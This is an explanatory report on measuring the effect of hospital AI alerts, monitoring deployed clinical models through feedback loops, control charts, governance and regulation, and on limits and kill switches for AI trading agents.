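An alert can be accurate and popular with staff and still make no difference to patients. To measure its effect, researchers have to compare patients treated with the alert to similar patients treated without it, and the main difficulty is making sure the two groups are similar. Four large studies of hospital alerts show different ways to make this comparison.

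TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis alert, monitored 590,736 patients at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues reported on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. Aaron Boussina and colleagues compared sepsis patients before and after another sepsis model, COMPOSER, went live in two emergency departments at the University of California, San Diego in December 2022. In Saudi Arabia, Yaseen Arabi and colleagues switched on a sepsis alert in 45 wards at different times, in random order. Sarah Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two US health systems to use or not use CONCERN, a model that uses how often, and when, nurses record their observations to warn that a patient may be deteriorating.

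| Study | Comparison | Patients | Effect on deaths in hospital (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREWS (2022) | Flagged patients with and without a prompt response | 6,877 | 3.3 percentage points lower with a prompt response (1.7 to 5.1) |
| COMPOSER (2024) | Before and after | 6,217 | 1.9 percentage points lower (0.3 to 3.5) |
| Saudi wards (2024) | Stepped rollout in random order | 60,055 | Risk 15% lower (7% to 23%) |
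| CONCERN (2025) | Randomised wards | 60,893 | Rate 36% lower (22% to 47%) |

The TREWS comparison is the weakest evidence about the alert's effect, despite its size. It compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. Clinicians may respond faster to patients with typical symptoms, who are easier to treat, or on shifts with more staff. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but that may not have removed these differences. The result is evidence that prompt responses are associated with survival, but it doesn't establish how many patients would have died without TREWS.

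Before-and-after studies are cheap and need no control group, but anything else that changed between the two periods can look like an effect of the model. If sepsis mortality was already falling by one percentage point a year, a useless alert would seem to save one patient in 100. The COMPOSER researchers used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without the tool. But their "before" period included waves of COVID-19, and their "after" period lasted only 145 days, from December to April. The lower end of the confidence interval, 0.3 percentage points, is close to no effect.

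A stepped rollout reduces this problem and suits hospitals that intend to give every ward the alert eventually. During the rollout, some wards have the alert and others don't yet, so a general fall in deaths appears in both. But more wards have the alert late in the study than early, so researchers have to separate the alert's effect from that of time. This was a particular concern in the Saudi trial, which ran from October 2019 to July 2021, through the worst of the pandemic. Its alert used a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, without machine learning. Hospitals should therefore compare an AI model with a simple score as well as with no alert.

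Randomisation is the best protection against hidden differences between groups. CONCERN's researchers randomised whole units rather than individual patients because a nurse who sees one patient's score may also treat the next patient differently. But with only 74 units, chance differences between them could affect the result, and staff knew whether they had the warning. The 36% fall is also larger than one would expect from a warning score alone, so a second trial would be valuable.

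The same trial found 25% more unexpected transfers to intensive care (confidence interval 9% to 43%). Moving patients earlier may be how the warning saved lives. Earlier transfers also take up beds that other wards need, and a hospital with a full intensive-care unit might not get the same benefit.

Published trials of clinical AI are mostly favourable. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, reviewed 86 trials and found that 70 (81%) reported success on their main measure. Researchers may not publish disappointing trials, and many of the 86 tested image-reading tools, for which success is easier to define than for a ward alert. For sepsis models, *Progress in sepsis prediction models* still described evidence on patients' outcomes as scarce in February 2026.

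#### Why one hospital can rarely do it alone

Suppose 10% of deteriorating patients die and the alert would reduce this to 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a trial needs about

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

deteriorating patients in each group. The invented hospital has about 1,800 a year, so it would need three and a half years even if it could randomise individual patients. Randomising wards makes the trial larger, because patients on the same ward share staff and habits. With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of just 0.01 between them, the number roughly doubles (1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99).

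Most hospitals will therefore have to rely on trials done elsewhere or join one. They can skip their own comparison if a good trial tested the same model with a similar threshold and response team, but they should still check that their staff respond as quickly as staff did in the trial.

*DEPLOYR* suggests an easier design for hospitals that show an alert only above a certain score. If the threshold is 25, patients who score 24 and 26 are probably about equally ill, but the alert appears only for those who score 26. A difference in their outcomes is evidence of the alert's effect. This "regression discontinuity" design measures the effect only for patients near the threshold, so it can miss a large benefit for the sickest. It also works less well when the model recalculates the score every 15 minutes, because a patient at 24 may soon reach 26.

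### Deciding whether to release

The hospital now has to choose a threshold. Suppose the silent trial gave the results below, and each alert takes a nurse 15 minutes. All the figures are illustrative.

| Threshold | Alerts a day | Deteriorations flagged, out of 5 a day | Positive predictive value | Nurse-hours a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 12 | 3 | 25% | 3 |
| Medium | 20 | 4 | 20% | 5 |
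| Low | 40 | 4.5 | 11% | 10 |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one flags one more patient a day and takes two more hours of nursing. Moving from medium to low flags one more patient every two days, and each of those patients takes ten more hours. If managers can free six nurse-hours a day, the medium threshold is the lowest the hospital can staff. The hospital should then separately check how long patients wait for the response team, since a few extra calls can put a busy team far behind.

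A threshold that works on average may fail a particular group. In the Massachusetts study, the same threshold caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but 35% in those under 34. It also wrongly flagged about 2,300 stays by older patients and about 60 by younger ones. The young group had only 54 sepsis cases, so the true figure for that group could be anywhere from about 22% to 48%, but even 48% is well below the older group's rate. A hospital with similar results could tell nurses not to be reassured when a young patient has no alert. Performance differed little by sex or race in the Massachusetts study, and Wong and colleagues found no major unexplained differences at their four health systems.

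Finally, the hospital should write its stopping rules before the release, because people who have spent a year on a project will find reasons to continue. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026) recommends setting the criteria for taking a tool offline when it is deployed, rather than after a problem has become obvious. The invented hospital might decide to pause the alert if it flags 32 or fewer of 50 consecutive deteriorations. This rule has a less than 1% chance of pausing the alert if its sensitivity is still 80%, and about a 75% chance if sensitivity has dropped to 60%. With the alert on every ward, the hospital would see 50 deteriorations in ten days, though the count becomes harder to interpret once alerts change treatment.

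Other rules could cover harm caused by how staff react to the alert. For example, the hospital could pause the alert if any flagged patient waits more than an hour on two days in the same week, or if missed medication rounds rise by a fifth. Because the hospital would check about 36 groups of 50 deteriorations over a year, even a sound alert would have roughly a one in five chance of failing at least once. After a breach, the hospital should therefore switch the alert off, start a review within a set number of days, and use the paper charts until someone named in advance decides whether to restart the alert.

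## Monitoring a clinical model that changes its own data

Once nurses act on the alert, they change the outcomes that the hospital uses to judge it. If a nurse responds in time to an accurate alert, the patient may never deteriorate, and the records then show a false alarm.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without the alert. The model flags 80 of these 100 patients and 120 others, and treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 80.

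| | If nobody sees the alerts | If nurses act on them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged patients who do not | 120 | 160 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Other patients who do not | 780 | 780 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80/100 = 80% | 40/60 = 67% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 80/200 = 40% | 40/200 = 20% |

The alert has spared 40 patients, and the model is the same as before, yet both measures have dropped. If the true sensitivity is s and treatment prevents a share e of the flagged deteriorations, then

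measured sensitivity = s(1 − e) / (1 − se)

and the measured positive predictive value is the true one multiplied by 1 − e. The more effective the treatment, the worse the model looks. If treatment prevented every flagged deterioration, both measures would be zero.

This undermines the stopping rule in the hospital's release plan, which pauses the alert if it flags 32 or fewer of 50 consecutive deteriorations. With treatment this effective, a model whose true sensitivity is still 80% has about a 40% chance of failing any given check.

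The total number of deteriorations helps distinguish a useful alert from a failing model. In the example, it falls from 100 to 60 because the alert works. If the model had got worse and the alerts were helping nobody, the total would still be about 100. But a mild winter can also lower the total, so a fall suggests that the alert works but doesn't prove it.

### What a retrained model learns

Developers often retrain a model on recent records to correct for drift. In the example, 40 of the 200 flagged patients in those records deteriorated, so the retrained model estimates their risk at 20%, when it would be 40% without the alert. If the hospital sends alerts only for risks above 30%, these patients no longer trigger one, and 40 more of them deteriorate. The next year's records show a 40% risk again, so another retraining brings the alerts back.

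A more effective treatment would make the error larger. If treatment prevented 94% of deteriorations among flagged patients, they would look about as safe as unflagged patients, whose risk is 2.5%.

Researchers encountered a version of this problem in the 1990s, when a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia associated asthma with lower risk. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. No model had influenced those decisions, but the treatment made the patients' risk look lower in the records, as it does when a model prompts the treatment.

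Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated how clinical models change their own data, using records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two US health systems. After one retraining, a mortality model's specificity fell by 9% to 39%. A hospital's use of one model can also degrade the data for models it adopts later. When the researchers built the mortality model after a kidney-injury model was already in use, its specificity was 8% to 15% lower. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

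*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) also used intensive-care records, to simulate a model whose predictions influenced the outcomes that clinicians recorded. If a model wrongly predicts sepsis and the doctor records sepsis because of it, the next version learns from that record as if it were correct. When clinicians accepted every prediction, the false positive rate (the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags) grew uncontrollably with the number of updates. Suppose each version repeats the old errors and wrongly flags another 10% of the remaining patients without sepsis. The false positive rate would be 10% in the first version, 19% in the second and 65% in the tenth.

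Effective treatment makes flagged patients look safer than they are, while diagnoses copied from the model make them look sicker. A sepsis alert could have both effects, so a hospital can't assume it knows whether its data overstate or understate patients' risk.

*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) described such feedback loops as not yet observed in health care, and the evidence for them still comes mostly from simulations. Assuming that clinicians accept every prediction is also extreme, since real clinicians ignore many alerts. But a hospital can't avoid the problem simply by never retraining. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) explains that a model's performance decays if it is retrained too rarely, and that retraining too often can destabilise it.

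### Predictions that make themselves come true

The invented alert directs extra care to patients at high risk. Doctors use some other models to decide who should not receive a treatment that is scarce or has serious side effects. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a model can harm patients and still look accurate.

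In a hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the end-stage cancer patients likely to live longest, to spare the others the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients who benefited most from treatment.

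Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with each type of tumour. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survive six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the first group, but without it only 25 of the second group survive. The new policy therefore causes 15 more deaths within six months. These deaths widen the survival gap between the groups, which raises the model's AUC from 0.60 to 0.68 and makes the model look better.

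Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting like this one, the AUC cannot fall after release as long as the treatment harms no group. This holds no matter how accurate the model was on past data, so a good local validation offers no protection.

The alert is the reverse case. In the example at the start of this section, its AUC falls from 0.83 to 0.75 because the flagged patients do better than they would have without it. A hospital that withdrew the alert because its AUC fell would lose an alert that works.

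Calibration can mislead in a similar way. A model is calibrated if, for instance, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% risk have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after release, it has not changed treatment for anyone whose outcome depended on the treatment. In the example, the flagged patients' rate of deterioration drops from 40% to 20%. If it had stayed at 40%, the model would have passed the calibration check perfectly even though the alerts had prevented nothing.

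These proofs assume that the model divides patients into only two groups, and that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Few hospitals meet these conditions, and a falling AUC can also mean that the model no longer suits the patients. The results are best used as a warning against judging a deployed model by its accuracy alone.

Self-fulfilling predictions also prevent doctors from learning whether a treatment would have worked. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If people who have had stem-cell transplants fall below that threshold, none of them receives ECMO. The hospital's records would then not show it if the technology improved enough to save them.

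*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that this problem exists even when the prediction doesn't change the outcome. A patient who dies after doctors withdraw treatment might have died anyway, but nobody can tell whether the prediction was right.

### Recovering the model's true accuracy

To judge a live model, the hospital has to estimate what would have happened without it. The easiest way to prepare is to record who saw each alert, when they saw it and what treatment followed, and every other remedy depends on these records.

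One use for them is to remove the affected outcomes before retraining. Adam and colleagues propose discarding records that the model may have mislabelled, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Both approaches leave less data to learn from, and discarding can make the bias worse. Suppose nurses act on 150 of the 200 alerts and dismiss the other 50, and only four of the dismissed patients deteriorate. A hospital that discarded the records of every treated patient would estimate the risk at 8%, which is further from the true 40% than the uncorrected estimate of 20%.

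A causal estimate instead keeps the treated patients and adjusts for the treatment. In the example, if the hospital knows that treatment prevents half of the deteriorations, it can divide the observed 20% by 0.5 and recover the true 40%. If it wrongly believed that treatment prevented only 30%, it would divide by 0.7 and get 29%. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on the quality of the evidence on the treatment's effect.

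That evidence should ideally come from a large randomised trial. Without one, analysts have to compare treated and untreated patients who look alike in the records. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome. A nurse may act on an alert because the patient looks grey and frightened, but the records often omit such observations.

The most reliable way to check accuracy is to withhold a random fraction of alerts. If the hospital withholds one alert in ten, 20 of the 200 flagged patients receive ordinary care, and about eight of them deteriorate. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 80 deteriorations among all 200 if no alerts were shown, which recovers the positive predictive value of 40%. Adding the 20 deteriorations among unflagged patients brings the total to 100, which recovers the sensitivity of 80%.

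The invented hospital has 20 alerts a day, so hiding one in ten would give 180 hidden alerts in three months. That is enough to measure a positive predictive value of 20% to within about 6 percentage points. But about 36 of those 180 patients would deteriorate, and if alerts prevent half of such cases, showing the alerts would have prevented 18 of them.

The ethical objection is that, for those 18 patients, the hospital would be hiding a warning it trusts from the nurse who could act on it. Clinicians have a duty to the patient they are treating, who gains nothing from better statistics. The hospital could also hardly ask for consent in the minutes after an alert fires.

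Defenders of withholding alerts from some patients reply that nobody knows whether a new alert helps until someone compares patients with and without it. An alert can also harm other patients by taking nurses away from them. They add that patients without alerts still get ordinary checks, and that a hospital that can't tell when its model is failing puts all its patients at risk.

This reply is convincing for a new alert that no trial has tested, as long as an ethics committee approves the plan and can stop it. It is much weaker once a good trial has found that the alert saves lives. The hospital could then withhold alerts only for patients who score just above the threshold, who would probably be harmed least, though it would learn little about the sickest patients. It can also keep the records from its silent trial as a clean reference, but they will become less relevant as patients and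 treatments change.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives the model to only some caregivers, chosen at random, because it measures whether patients benefit. Few hospitals can run such a trial alone, so most will have to combine imperfect measures for routine monitoring.

### What to measure, how often, and who acts

Outcomes often take weeks to confirm, and treatment distorts them. The hospital should therefore also monitor the steps that come before them. A routine for the invented hospital might look like this:

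| Stage | What to measure | How often | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Age of the latest results and share of missing values | Every few minutes | Duty manager for clinical systems |
| Input | Patients' ages, diagnoses and wards | Weekly | Data scientist responsible for the model |
| Output | Alerts per 100 patients and the spread of scores, overall and by age group | Daily | Data scientist responsible for the model |
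| Staff response | Longest current wait for the response team | Continuously | Senior nurse on duty |
| Staff response | Time to reach flagged patients and share of alerts that staff dismiss | Weekly | Clinical lead |
| Patient outcome | Deteriorations, deaths, transfers to intensive care, and missed care for other patients | Monthly | Clinical lead, who reports to the hospital's AI committee |

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends a similar mix, with alert volume, override rates and response times alongside accuracy and outcomes.

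A common measure of change in the patients is the population stability index. Analysts divide patients into bands, such as age groups, and compare each band's share now with its share in the original data:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* suggests, for example, alerting the monitoring team when the index goes above 0.25. That is a loose limit. If the share of patients over 70 started at 40%, it would have to reach about 65% before an index with two age bands passed 0.25, and nurses would notice the change long before then. At 60%, the index would be only 0.16.

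A model can stay accurate even when the patients change. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore argue for separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for loss of performance. A hospital that tests only for changes in the data may retrain a model that still works and contaminate it with outcomes altered by treatment.

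*AI Monitoring*, from the US non-profit Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a model for heart-failure readmissions whose AUC passed the usual standard. The oversight committee asked how often the model was right about patients it flagged as high-risk, and learned that it was wrong about most of them. IHI reports that some organisations share responsibility for each model among a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist. This covers the necessary skills, but each limit still needs a single owner.

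Joyce and colleagues recommend that, where possible, people other than those who deployed a tool should oversee it. They also report that Duke Health added an AI flag to its ordinary safety-incident report form. A clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the investigation of flagged incidents, and a separate register collects complaints about issues such as usability.

### Setting limits on a control chart

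A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits usually set three standard deviations above and below its normal average. Factories have used them since the 1920s to tell real changes from ordinary variation.

The invented hospital has 20 alerts a day among 400 patients, so each patient has a 5% chance of triggering one. If patients trigger alerts independently and at most once a day, the standard deviation of the daily count is

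√(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4

and the limits are 20 ± 3 × 4.4, or about 7 and 33. The lower limit matters too, because a day with five alerts may mean that the laboratory feed has stalled.

If the average rose to 27 alerts a day, most days would still fall within these limits, even though seven extra alerts a day increased the mean wait from two hours to nearly nine in the earlier queue calculation. Each day would have about a 10% chance of exceeding the upper limit of 33, so the chart would take about ten days to signal. Charting the weekly average works better. With an upper limit of about 25, it would have about a six in seven chance of detecting the rise each week, but the response team would still have fallen behind days earlier.

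The hospital therefore needs a second limit, based on how many alerts its staff can handle. If the team can handle 23 alerts a day, ordinary variation alone would take the count past 23 on about one day in five. The hospital should bring in extra staff or temporarily raise the alert threshold when the count passes this limit, and investigate the model when it passes the statistical limit.

The chart's limits should also be adjusted for the number of patients. If alerts rose by 43% while inpatients fell by 35%, as happened at US hospitals in spring 2020, this hospital would have about 29 alerts among 260 patients. That is below the usual limit of 33 but above the correct limit for 260 patients, which is about 24.

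Because real alerts come in bunches, the hospital should check the limits against the daily counts from its silent trial and widen them if necessary. Accuracy also varies. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 model whose AUC averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74.

More charts also mean more false alarms. With limits at three standard deviations, a typical chart gives a false signal on about 0.27% of days. A hospital with 20 independent charts would have at least one false signal on about 19 days a year. A few measures with an agreed response are better than a large dashboard that staff learn to ignore.

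### Two approaches from Stanford

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the three-part framework that Stanford Health Care uses to monitor predictive and generative AI. System integrity covers whether the software is running, whether it produces errors, and whether changes to other systems have affected it. Performance covers whether the AI stays accurate as medical practice and incoming data change. Impact covers whether clinicians and patients still benefit.

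For each system, the monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes, and what they should do, such as updating the system, modifying it or taking it out of use. Measuring impact as well as performance is especially useful when treatment alters outcomes, because an alert that prevents deteriorations could score worse on performance but well on impact. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is costly for hospitals with limited resources, and that departments can disagree about what success means. The framework is a practical template from one well-funded academic centre, not evidence that hospitals using it have fewer accidents.

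Another Stanford group has developed a way to monitor a model without waiting for outcomes. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) trained five extra models to do the same task as a primary model, which looks for bleeding in brain scans. They use the share of the five that agree with the primary model as a measure of confidence. If few agree, the radiologist can look again or ask a colleague. The method requires only the primary model's answer, so a hospital can use it with commercial software whose inner workings are secret.

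The researchers tested it on nearly 3,000 scans. When the primary model reported a bleed, the accuracy gained from low-confidence warnings outweighed the false alarms, however common bleeds were. When it reported no bleed, the warnings helped only modestly where bleeds were common, and the false alarms often outweighed the benefit where bleeds were rare.

Suppose the primary model clears 1,000 scans, and the monitor flags 80% of its misses and 10% of its correct answers. If 50 of those scans contain a bleed, radiologists recheck 135 flagged scans and find 40 bleeds. If only five do, they recheck about 104 and find four.

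The method relies on agreement between models, so treatment after the scan can't distort the signal. But all six models can make the same mistake. Fang and colleagues found that the monitor's errors were mostly on scans that radiologists also find difficult, such as those with very faint bleeds. Its performance also varied by sex, age and race. Each new use needs its own set of labelled scans. The method is better suited to images, where the answer already exists when the model runs, than to predicting which patients will deteriorate.

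### How many hospitals monitor their models

The best figures come from the US government's analysis of the American Hospital Association survey. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report that 79% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch in 2024, but only 58% did so for all or most of them. Another 18% answered "don't know", which is worrying because the respondent is supposed to be the person who knows most about the hospital's technology. That leaves about 3% that said they did no monitoring.

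The 58% figure appears to be the share of hospitals that monitor all or most of their models, though some later accounts give it as the share that monitor at all. Even the correct figures probably overstate how much hospitals monitor. About half of the hospitals invited replied, and the survey counted any evaluation after launch, so a hospital that checked a model's accuracy once could answer yes.

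Most institutions in the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* used ad hoc methods to monitor AI. One informatics chief recalled that nobody was monitoring anything about five years earlier, and that an annual check was the first improvement. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes radiology AI monitoring as often manual and reactive, and IHI reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews.

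Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals held more than one group accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. A dedicated AI committee was the most common accountable group, at 66%. Several groups may catch more problems than one, but the survey can't show whether any of them has the authority to switch a model off at night.

Hospitals also have more to monitor than they did in 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. A program that writes discharge summaries has no single outcome to compare with its output, so clinicians have to read samples. IHI says best practice is still developing.

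Nobody has good evidence on which kind of monitoring prevents the most harm. El Arab and colleagues describe their recommendations as a synthesis that no one has yet validated in practice.

### What the rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device, including some tools that support clinical decisions. Many administrative and documentation tools are outside its authority, and Joyce and colleagues call the overall US framework fragmented. Manufacturers must already report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but this rule does little good if the staff who see the injury don't know that AI contributed to it.

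The FDA also lets manufacturers seek advance approval for planned changes, including retraining, through a "predetermined change control plan". Van Amsterdam and colleagues object that the FDA's guiding principles for such plans, and for machine learning generally, focus mainly on predictive performance. A manufacturer could follow an approved plan, retrain its model on outcomes that treatment had altered, and pass a test that used outcomes altered in the same way. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

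The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to monitor them after sale. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* suggests dividing this work into technical, clinical and organisational monitoring, including how often physicians override the system. Hospitals must also monitor the system as its instructions direct and suspend it if they believe it has become dangerous. To address retraining loops, Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs.

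These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, manufacturers must follow the EU's existing medical-device law, which requires them to monitor their products after sale but was not written with retraining loops in mind.

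In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance recommends that hospitals keep monitoring quality after deployment and report safety incidents confidentially. It counts a decline in a model's performance as a patient safety event, along with unsafe recommendations and near misses.

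## Monitoring and halting AI trading

A hospital can go back to paper charts when it switches off its alert, but a fund manager that switches off a trading agent still owns everything the agent has bought and may be halfway through a sale. The cost of stopping the agent depends on what it and other firms are doing at that moment.

### Limits and alerts inside the firm

In *Agents of change*, a June speech to central bankers, Breeden (2026) doubts that firms can realistically keep a person in the loop for everything an agent does. Most live controls therefore have to be automatic. Software outside the agent checks each order before it leaves the firm and blocks any that is too large, is priced too far from the current price, or would take a holding past its limit. Because an agent can split a large order into small ones, the firm also needs limits on total orders over ten minutes and over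 a day.

Loss limits are harder to set. At a daily volatility of 0.8%, the invented agent's £100 million portfolio typically gains or loses about £0.8 million a day. If price moves followed a normal distribution, it would exceed a £2 million daily loss limit on only one or two days a year. In a crisis with 2% volatility, it would exceed that limit about one day in six, and other funds would hit their own loss limits on the same days. A better limit caps how far the portfolio can fall below what it would have been worth if the agent had not traded. Such a limit catches the agent's mistakes without being triggered by a general fall in the market.

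The EU regulation on algorithmic trading requires alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them, but a person may need minutes to understand an alert. Knight Capital's positions, for example, kept growing while its staff looked for the fault. A firm can therefore set an alert at, say, 70% of each limit and an automatic stop at 100%.

Even specialist firms have gaps in these controls. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined firms that trade with their own money (ten, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*). Most understood their obligations, but compliance varied widely. Reed Smith's *FCA multi firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists unclear ownership of trade controls, inconsistent testing records and under-resourced surveillance among the weaknesses. The review covered trading algorithms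 in general, but firms with these gaps would probably find AI agents harder to control because agents behave less predictably.

### What a kill switch should stop

A kill switch can do three different things, and a firm has to decide beforehand which of them it wants.

| Action | What it prevents | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block new orders | Any further decisions by the agent reaching the market | Open orders, which may still trade at out-of-date prices |
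| Cancel open orders | Further trades from orders already sent | The existing positions, including half-finished hedges |
| Close positions | Further losses on those positions | The cost of selling quickly, and the effect on everyone else's prices |

Suppose the agent has sold £12 million of shares in its £20 million sale, has open orders for another £3 million, and has not yet sent orders for the last £5 million. If the switch only blocks new orders, the £3 million may still sell. If it also cancels open orders, the fund keeps £88 million of shares, and at 1.25% volatility its measured risk is £2.2 million, still above the £2 million limit. Closing the positions would mean selling all £88 million, which by the square-root rule would move prices about twice as far as the original £20 million sale. All these figures are illustrative.

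An abrupt stop can also leave a fund unprotected. Suppose a different agent buys £10 million of shares for a fund and is about to sell £10 million of index futures, which would offset almost all of the fund's loss if the market fell. If someone uses the switch between the two trades, a 3% fall costs the fund £300,000.

Halting AI trading may also hurt other investors. The FCA describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity, because they stand ready to buy and sell, and as a link between fragmented markets. In the earlier price-loop example, $10bn of sales moved the price 1%, and a 2% shock became a 5% fall. If kill switches removed a fifth of the buying capacity, $8bn of sales would move the price 1%. The amplification factor would rise from 0.6 to 0.75, and the same 2% shock would become an 8% fall. Firms that paused their own systems in the 2010 flash crash reduced buying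 capacity in this way.

The best automatic response is usually to block new orders and cancel open ones. The firm can then allow only orders that reduce risk, such as the missing futures sale, and have a trader decide what to do with the remaining positions. Automatically closing positions is more dangerous, because if the switches at 50 funds all sold at the same loss, they would recreate the forced selling they are meant to contain.

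The switch that halts an agent's trading should not depend on the agent or on the company that supplies its model. If the supplier's service fails, the agent stops making decisions but its open orders remain in the market. Many exchanges offer to cancel a firm's orders when its connection drops, which helps here. An agent that trades through three brokers needs a switch that reaches all three and cancels its passwords. The firm should test the switch with small live orders, including in the middle of a hedged trade.

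### Estimating correlation from totals

No single firm can see herding, because each knows only its own orders. An authority can estimate herding from the standard deviation of each firm's daily net orders (purchases minus sales) and the firms' combined net orders for each day, without examining every pair of firms.

Suppose 50 firms' daily net orders each have a standard deviation σ of £10 million. If the orders are unrelated, the standard deviation of their sum is

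£10 million × √50 ≈ £71 million

If the authority observes £300 million instead, the firms must often be trading in the same direction. The variance formula from the discussion of similar traders was Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of firms and ρ is the correlation between any two. Calling the observed standard deviation of the sum S, and solving for ρ, gives

ρ = (S² / (Nσ²) − 1) / (N − 1)

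With these illustrative numbers, S²/(Nσ²) is 90,000/5,000 = 18, so ρ is 17/49, or about 0.35. The total for the 50 firms varies as much as it would for 50/18, or about 2.8, independent firms of the same combined size.

The calculation assumes that all firms have the same standard deviation. If they differ, the authority can use

ρ = (S² − Σσᵢ²) / ((Σσᵢ)² − Σσᵢ²)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of firm i's orders. The result is then an average that gives more weight to pairs of large firms. The firms must also measure their orders over the same hours and in the same securities. And the group must be only part of the market, because every purchase is somebody else's sale and the net orders of all traders together are always zero.

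Short records make the estimate imprecise. With 60 trading days of data, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.24 to 0.53, assuming daily values are independent and normally distributed. A longer record narrows the interval only if the correlation stays the same throughout, which is doubtful.

An average over all 60 days can hide herding on the few days when it matters most. If the firms' orders were unrelated on 57 days and moved exactly in step on the other three, the estimate would be about 0.05, and a supervisor would see almost no herding even though all 50 firms had traded together three times. The authority should therefore make a separate estimate for days of high volatility, pooling several years of data to collect enough of them.

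A high correlation may come from shared news rather than shared models. To distinguish the two, the authority could compare firms that use AI agents with similar firms that don't, on the same days, and see which group's trades are more correlated. It also has to compare the combined orders with the size of the market. A net sale of £300 million is 1% of a day's trading in a market with £30 billion of daily trading, but 30% in one with £1 billion.

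### What supervisors can see

Supervisors already hold much of the data for this calculation. EU and UK rules require firms to report completed trades by the end of the next working day and to identify the person or algorithm responsible for each decision. In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which the SEC ordered after the flash crash of May 2010, records orders, changes and cancellations in listed shares and options. It does not cover futures, where the crash accelerated.

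The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* illustrates what such data can reveal. It used transaction reports and data on short-term lending to follow hedge funds through the market turmoil that began in late February. Their net borrowing against UK government bonds was £100 billion in December and had fallen by about 40% by mid-April, as they unwound positions that many of them shared. They sold about twice as much as pension funds and insurers did before the Bank intervened in the bond crisis of autumn 2022. But the 2022 sales came within a week and overwhelmed the market, while the hedge funds sold over about a month and other investors absorbed the sales. A supervisor therefore needs to know how quickly firms are selling as well as how alike they are.

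The data have two important gaps. Reports that arrive the next day can help regulators find a pattern that has built up over months, but they are too late for responding to a fall that lasts minutes. Regulators also can't tell from an algorithm's identification code which AI model it uses, which company supplies the model, or what instructions the firm gave it. Two funds with different codes may depend on the same model version. The Bank and the FCA ask about suppliers in their survey, but they run it only about every two years, so they can't match the answers to one morning's orders.

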